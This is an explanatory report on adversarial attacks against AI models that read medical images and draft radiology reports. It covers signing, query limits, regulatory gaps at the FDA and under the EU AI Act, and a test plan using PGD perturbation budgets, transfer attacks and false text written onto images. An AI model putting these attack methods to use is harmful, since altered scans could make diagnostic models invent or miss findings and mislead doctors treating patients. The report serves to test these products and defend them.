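Some defences work whatever the model's weaknesses. For example, the scanner can digitally sign each image, which the DICOM standard already allows. It computes a short code from all the pixel values and encrypts the code with a secret key. Any computer with the matching public key can check the image, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed by one grey step. This would stop someone on the hospital network or in the PACS from altering a scan unnoticed, as long as the signing key stays secret.

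Windowing, resizing and compression also change pixels, so a hospital would have to sign the original scan, check the signature just before the model's software prepares the image, and protect everything after that point. Older scanners may be unable to sign scans. More importantly, a signature proves only that nobody changed the image after signing. A clinic that owns the scanner, or a patient with a phone, can alter the image before it is signed, and people who supply their own images often have the clearest motive to do so.

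Hiding the model's scores and limiting queries make it harder for an attacker to learn from the model's answers. A supplier can hide scores from users and still keep them for its own monitoring, so it loses little, although outside researchers lose a way to test the product. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch a 2,000-query attack to 20 days. An attacker with 20 accounts could still finish in one day, so the service should also compare incoming images across accounts. Neither hiding scores nor limiting queries helps against perturbations computed on a downloaded model.

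A hospital can also run a second model and have a radiologist review any scan on which the two disagree. This works best if the models have different encoders. Two products built on MedGemma's encoder would probably fail on the same images, and even separate encoders can share weaknesses, as the pathology pattern that harmed several of them shows. The models will also disagree on some ordinary scans, which adds to radiologists' work. If each model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of unaltered scans. Models that have learned similar things disagree less often, but one perturbation is more likely to fool both.

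## What should be tested before an image-reading assistant is used on patients?

Before a model drafts reports on patients, its supplier should measure how often it fabricates and misses findings on ordinary scans, routinely processed scans and scans altered by an adversarial attack. The published results for report-drafting products cover only ordinary scans. American rules do not yet specify a test for perturbed images, and the European law that mentions them will not apply to medical devices until 2028.

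### Products at the end of 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise software that analyses medical images before a company can sell it. Most such software goes through a 510(k) review, in which the company shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the product.

No cleared product appears to write free-text reports from images. After August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, the kind that composes new text.

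At least three companies hold an FDA breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports. According to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, Cognita received one for chest X-rays in March, reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology. Aidoc's First Read followed in June and Harrison.ai's software in November.

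An FDA breakthrough designation gives a company more regular contact with the agency, more flexible trial design where appropriate, and a prioritised review, but it does not clear the device for marketing. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, notes that the agency does not usually explain why a device qualified. Only 16% of designated devices have ever won authorisation, according to Harrison.ai's own announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

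The breakthrough designation can also cover only part of what a product does. Aidoc's designation covers detecting and describing four life-threatening findings, but *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a tool meant to draft text on more than 100 findings.

Some radiologists already use these drafts in patient care. Palmer reports that practices were running Cognita's and Aidoc's tools in research studies approved by ethics boards, and that a Connecticut hospital group planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

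The FDA has cleared products similar to an image-reading assistant. On July 28, 2026, it cleared SMART-B, which outlines a lesion on breast ultrasound images, grades it on the BI-RADS scale and puts the results into a report for a doctor to edit. SMART-B chooses from fixed categories, so it can make far fewer kinds of error than a model that writes free text. Innolitics (2026), which republishes FDA data, lists a similar breast-ultrasound product cleared in August. In September the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, one of the first cleared products built on a foundation model (a large model trained for general use and then adapted). The software finds and locates abnormalities (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

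### What the companies have measured

In Aidoc's study, the largest, radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports involved First Read. They found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with the software and 4.4% of those written without it, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. The published rates combine invented findings, such as a nodule that isn't there, with overlooked ones. They also describe the finished reports, so they do not show how often radiologists corrected errors in the draft.

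In Harrison.ai's pilot study, showing radiologists a draft reduced reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test on 14 urgent findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That figure should be reported with the rate of invented findings, because a model that listed all 14 findings for every patient would score 100%. The announcement doesn't give that rate. In Cognita's preliminary internal data, reading was 18% faster and detection improved by 16% to 65%, depending on the finding.

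None of these results involves perturbed images, and they leave out much of what a report contains. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten draft-writing models, told Palmer that the models are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and that judging whether a draft is acceptable is subjective.

SMART-B's validation is easier to examine because the FDA publishes a summary for each device it clears. According to SMART-B's summary (FDA, 2026), 16 radiologists read 589 cases with and without the software, a month apart. With it, their average sensitivity rose by 8.0 points and their specificity fell by 4.4. Working alone on 972 patients, the software caught 94.7% of cancers but correctly identified only 51.4% of harmless lesions as harmless. At these rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had cancer, it would flag about 95 of the cancers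 and 437 of the 900 harmless lesions. Any experiment on fabricated findings would have to subtract these false alarms first.

The company, See-Mode, checked that performance held up across patient age and race, lesion size and make of ultrasound machine. The summary does not mention security testing or tests on deliberately altered images, although the full submission is not public and may include them.

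An assistant's reading of text on images should be tested separately, including with false text. Staff often type notes such as "Right Breast" onto ultrasound images, and SMART-B reads them. On 1,240 images, it read 99.0% of the location notes and 98.1% of the measurements correctly. But someone who typed the wrong side onto an image could probably get the lesion reported in the wrong breast, and the accuracy test would still count the note as read correctly.

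### What the American rules ask for

The FDA regards any software that analyses an image as a medical device, and its January 6, 2026 guidance on decision support did not change that. The guidance exempts some programs that work only from text. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's findings into a summary with a specific recommendation. To qualify, a program must work with medical information without processing images, support a professional's decisions, and let that professional check the basis for its advice.

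A change to the pixels cannot affect such a program directly. But if a perturbed scan leads a drafting model to report a nodule and the radiologist leaves the finding in the report, the exempt program could then recommend a biopsy. A test of the drafting model alone would not show this.

In April 2026 the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. AuntMinnie reports that the agency did not accept a broad claim about users' ability to detect performance problems. The reader experiments support the agency. In one, screening readers caught far fewer cancers after an AI product had missed them. Because the review remains in place, the FDA could ask for attack results during it. It might not, since a new product has to match an older one that may never have been tested against attacks.

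Security law covers part of the problem. Since 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required the maker of a connected device to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, along with a list of the device's software components. FDA guidance on device cybersecurity also recommends that makers map likely threats and have testers try to break in. But a clinic can upload a perturbed mole photograph through its own account without breaking into the system, so a product could pass all these checks and still be easy to fool.

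FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to make a model err, among the cybersecurity threats to consider, but sets no perturbation budget, attack method or acceptable attack success rate. The draft is still labelled "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising it was a top priority for the coming 12 months. Even the final version will contain only non-binding recommendations.

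The FDA has no guidance specific to generative AI yet. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says proposes no policy, and asked for comments by October 19. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), the approach in the paper would set expectations based on how much a device's output matters clinically and how independently the device acts. The paper also suggests assessing competency much as medical schools and hospitals assess trainee doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

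An examination can measure a doctor's skill from a sample of cases because a doctor who reads 1,000 chest X-rays well will not misread the next one when every pixel shifts by a few grey steps. A model may misread it, so a good score on sampled cases predicts the model's performance on similar cases but is a poor guide to its performance on an image that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail.

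Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering letting independent organisations run benchmarks and keep the test data, which could help with attack testing. Storing one set of perturbed images would not be enough, since an image computed to fool one model often fails on another. The organisation would have to compute new images for each product, which requires the model's weights or something close to them.

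The FDA has also proposed files through which foundation model developers could give it information in confidence. The agency could use these to learn which products share an encoder and would therefore probably fail on the same images. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise any use of the model, and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety.

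### What the European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and is more specific about attacks than any American rule. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to corrupt the training data, and to inputs designed to make the model err, which the law calls adversarial examples. A model that drafts radiology reports would almost certainly count as high-risk, because European law already requires an outside body to assess such devices.

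The article leaves the measurements to technical standards. It sets no perturbation budget and does not specify whether a provider must resist an attacker who has the model's weights or only one who lacks them. A provider could also cite the words "where appropriate" to argue that encrypted transfer and a radiologist's signature are enough.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates, December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, with the later one for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

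### A test plan

Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that checking each possible finding separately would be infeasible. A tester can start with conditions that kill quickly, such as the four in Aidoc's designation, and check whether the model reports each one when it is absent or misses it when it is present.

Suppose the supplier collects 200 chest X-rays for each of the four findings and 200 that show none. It tries to hide the finding on each of the 800 abnormal X-rays and to fabricate each of the four findings on each of the 200 normal ones. That makes 1,600 attacks, or 4,800 at three perturbation budgets. With 100 PGD steps per attack, the supplier has to calculate 480,000 gradients. If each takes a second, one graphics processor needs less than six days. Five times as many steps would take four weeks, or one week on four processors.

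Radiologists then reread every X-ray on which the attack changed the finding, without knowing which images are altered. If there are 2,400 and each takes a minute, that is 40 hours of work, which is modest compared with a study like See-Mode's, in which 16 radiologists read 589 cases twice.

The supplier should report fabricated and missed findings separately at each perturbation budget, counting only X-rays that the model read correctly before the attack. Groups of 200 X-rays are large enough to reveal a serious weakness but too small to prove safety. If the attack produces no false findings of a collapsed lung in 200 normal X-rays, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

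Attackers with access to the model weights have fooled most undefended models almost every time, so every product might fail a test at a perturbation budget of 8/255 alone, and the results would not distinguish between them. Testing at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 shows how quickly each product becomes less reliable as the perturbation grows. For CT, the supplier should also state these budgets in Hounsfield units.

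| Test | Who can run it | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scans, with and without each finding | Supplier and hospital | Fabricated and missed findings, by urgency |
| Blank images in place of scans | Supplier and hospital | Share of correct answers that need no image |
| Plausible windows, compression and scanner faults | Supplier and hospital | Average error rate and worst case |
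| Attack with full access to the weights | Supplier or an independent laboratory | Induced errors of each kind at each budget |
| Transfer attack from several open models | Hospital or an independent laboratory | The same, for an outsider |
| False words in the image or file | Hospital | Share of reports that follow the words |
| Wrong drafts shown to radiologists | Supplier, in its reader study | Share of planted errors left in the final report |

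The hospital can contribute most by testing the complete path an image takes to the model. It should save altered scans as DICOM files, store them in its PACS and let its usual software pass them to the model. Whoever computes the perturbations should account for windowing and resizing, or the path will look more protective than it is. Comparing the results with those for images fed directly into the model shows how much protection the path gives.

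Some products, such as Harrison.ai's software, use earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports as well as the current scan. This might make an attack harder, because a perturbed scan would contradict the rest of the file, but it also gives an attacker more to alter. A tester should therefore perturb only the new scan and check whether the draft report still includes the false finding, then use the unaltered scan and insert a false sentence into an old report.

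The test in the last row of the table would require only a small addition to studies that companies already run. In these reader studies, radiologists normally see the product's own drafts, which are mostly right. If the company replaced some of the drafts with wrong ones, it would also learn how often readers remove an invented finding or add an omitted one. That rate is the best available estimate of what happens after a successful attack, and it applies equally to the model's ordinary mistakes.

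### After an update and in daily use

A supplier that changes the model has to compute the attacks again, because the old perturbed images may no longer work on the new version, which would make it look safer than it is. A new window setting, built-in prompt or scanner is also a reason to repeat the relevant tests.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, lets a company describe in advance which changes it will make and how it will assess them. A company could write the attack test into that plan, so that a version that did worse would need a new review before release. The FDA's database entry for SMART-B, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), shows that the agency authorised no such plan. If a product is built on another company's model, that model may change on the other company's schedule, and Katten notes that monitoring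 may have to cover it as well.

Once the software is in use, radiologists' edits are an easy source of data. A finding that a radiologist deletes from a draft may be one the software made up, and a finding the radiologist adds may be one it missed. If radiologists normally delete 20 findings per 1,000 drafts, chance alone would rarely produce more than 33, so a higher count would justify an investigation.

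Counting how often radiologists correct the assistant's drafts would reveal a faulty update, a new scanner whose images the model misreads, or an attack on many patients. It would not reveal an attacker who alters five scans a year, or any error that the radiologist also misses. The count could even fall because radiologists have become less careful. A hospital can check for this by rerunning a fixed set of scans with known answers every week, and by occasionally having a second radiologist read scans without the draft.

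Who should do this testing is unsettled. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that suppliers should ensure their products keep working well but do not always do so. Large academic hospitals examine their AI tools closely, but a small clinic probably cannot.

### Attack tests or ordinary security first?

The argument for spending on problems other than adversarial attacks is that those problems may affect more patients. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year, routine processing causes a wrong draft for 2% of them, and an attacker alters ten. Halving the routine errors would prevent 1,000 wrong drafts, while stopping every attack would prevent ten. There is also no public record of a computed perturbation on a real patient's image, whereas criminals regularly shut down hospital systems.

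Encrypting scans in transit and signing them at the scanner would also stop forged tumours and swapped scans, which mislead the radiologist as well as the model. A model that fails an attack test can be hardened with adversarial training, but this makes it less accurate on ordinary images.

Delay can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could keep useful tools from patients. Cognita's chief executive argues that the number of radiologists is not growing fast enough to meet demand, so some patients wait a long time for results.

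However, ordinary testing can miss this weakness, as the corruption tests did with MedGemma. Access security does not protect against people who supply their own images. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance because hardly anyone is looking for them. If many products come to share a few encoders, one attack could work in many hospitals at once, and replacing an encoder already in use would be slow.

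Much of the disagreement disappears if testing a model and defending it are separate decisions. Defences can reduce accuracy across all patients, while a test takes a few weeks of computing and some radiologists' time for each version. A product that fails the test can still be useful if people restrict its use accordingly. An insurer could require a human reading before the model approves a payment. An emergency department could guarantee that a radiologist reads every scan within a fixed time, so that no patient waits all day because the model missed a clot.

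The strongest remaining objection to this test is that a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. A supplier has an incentive to run only ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and publish the result. The test is therefore worth requiring only if someone independent runs it, or if the supplier publishes the perturbation budget, the number of steps and proof that accuracy falls to zero when the budget is large enough.

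Spending priorities should depend on who supplies the image and whether an expert reads it. A hospital whose radiologists read all its own scans should first pay for encrypted transfer, signed images and tests of routine processing, and ask the assistant's vendor for the results of its attack tests. If the person sending the image gains from a wrong answer, or if no expert will look at the image, the assistant should not be used until it has been tested against a serious attack.
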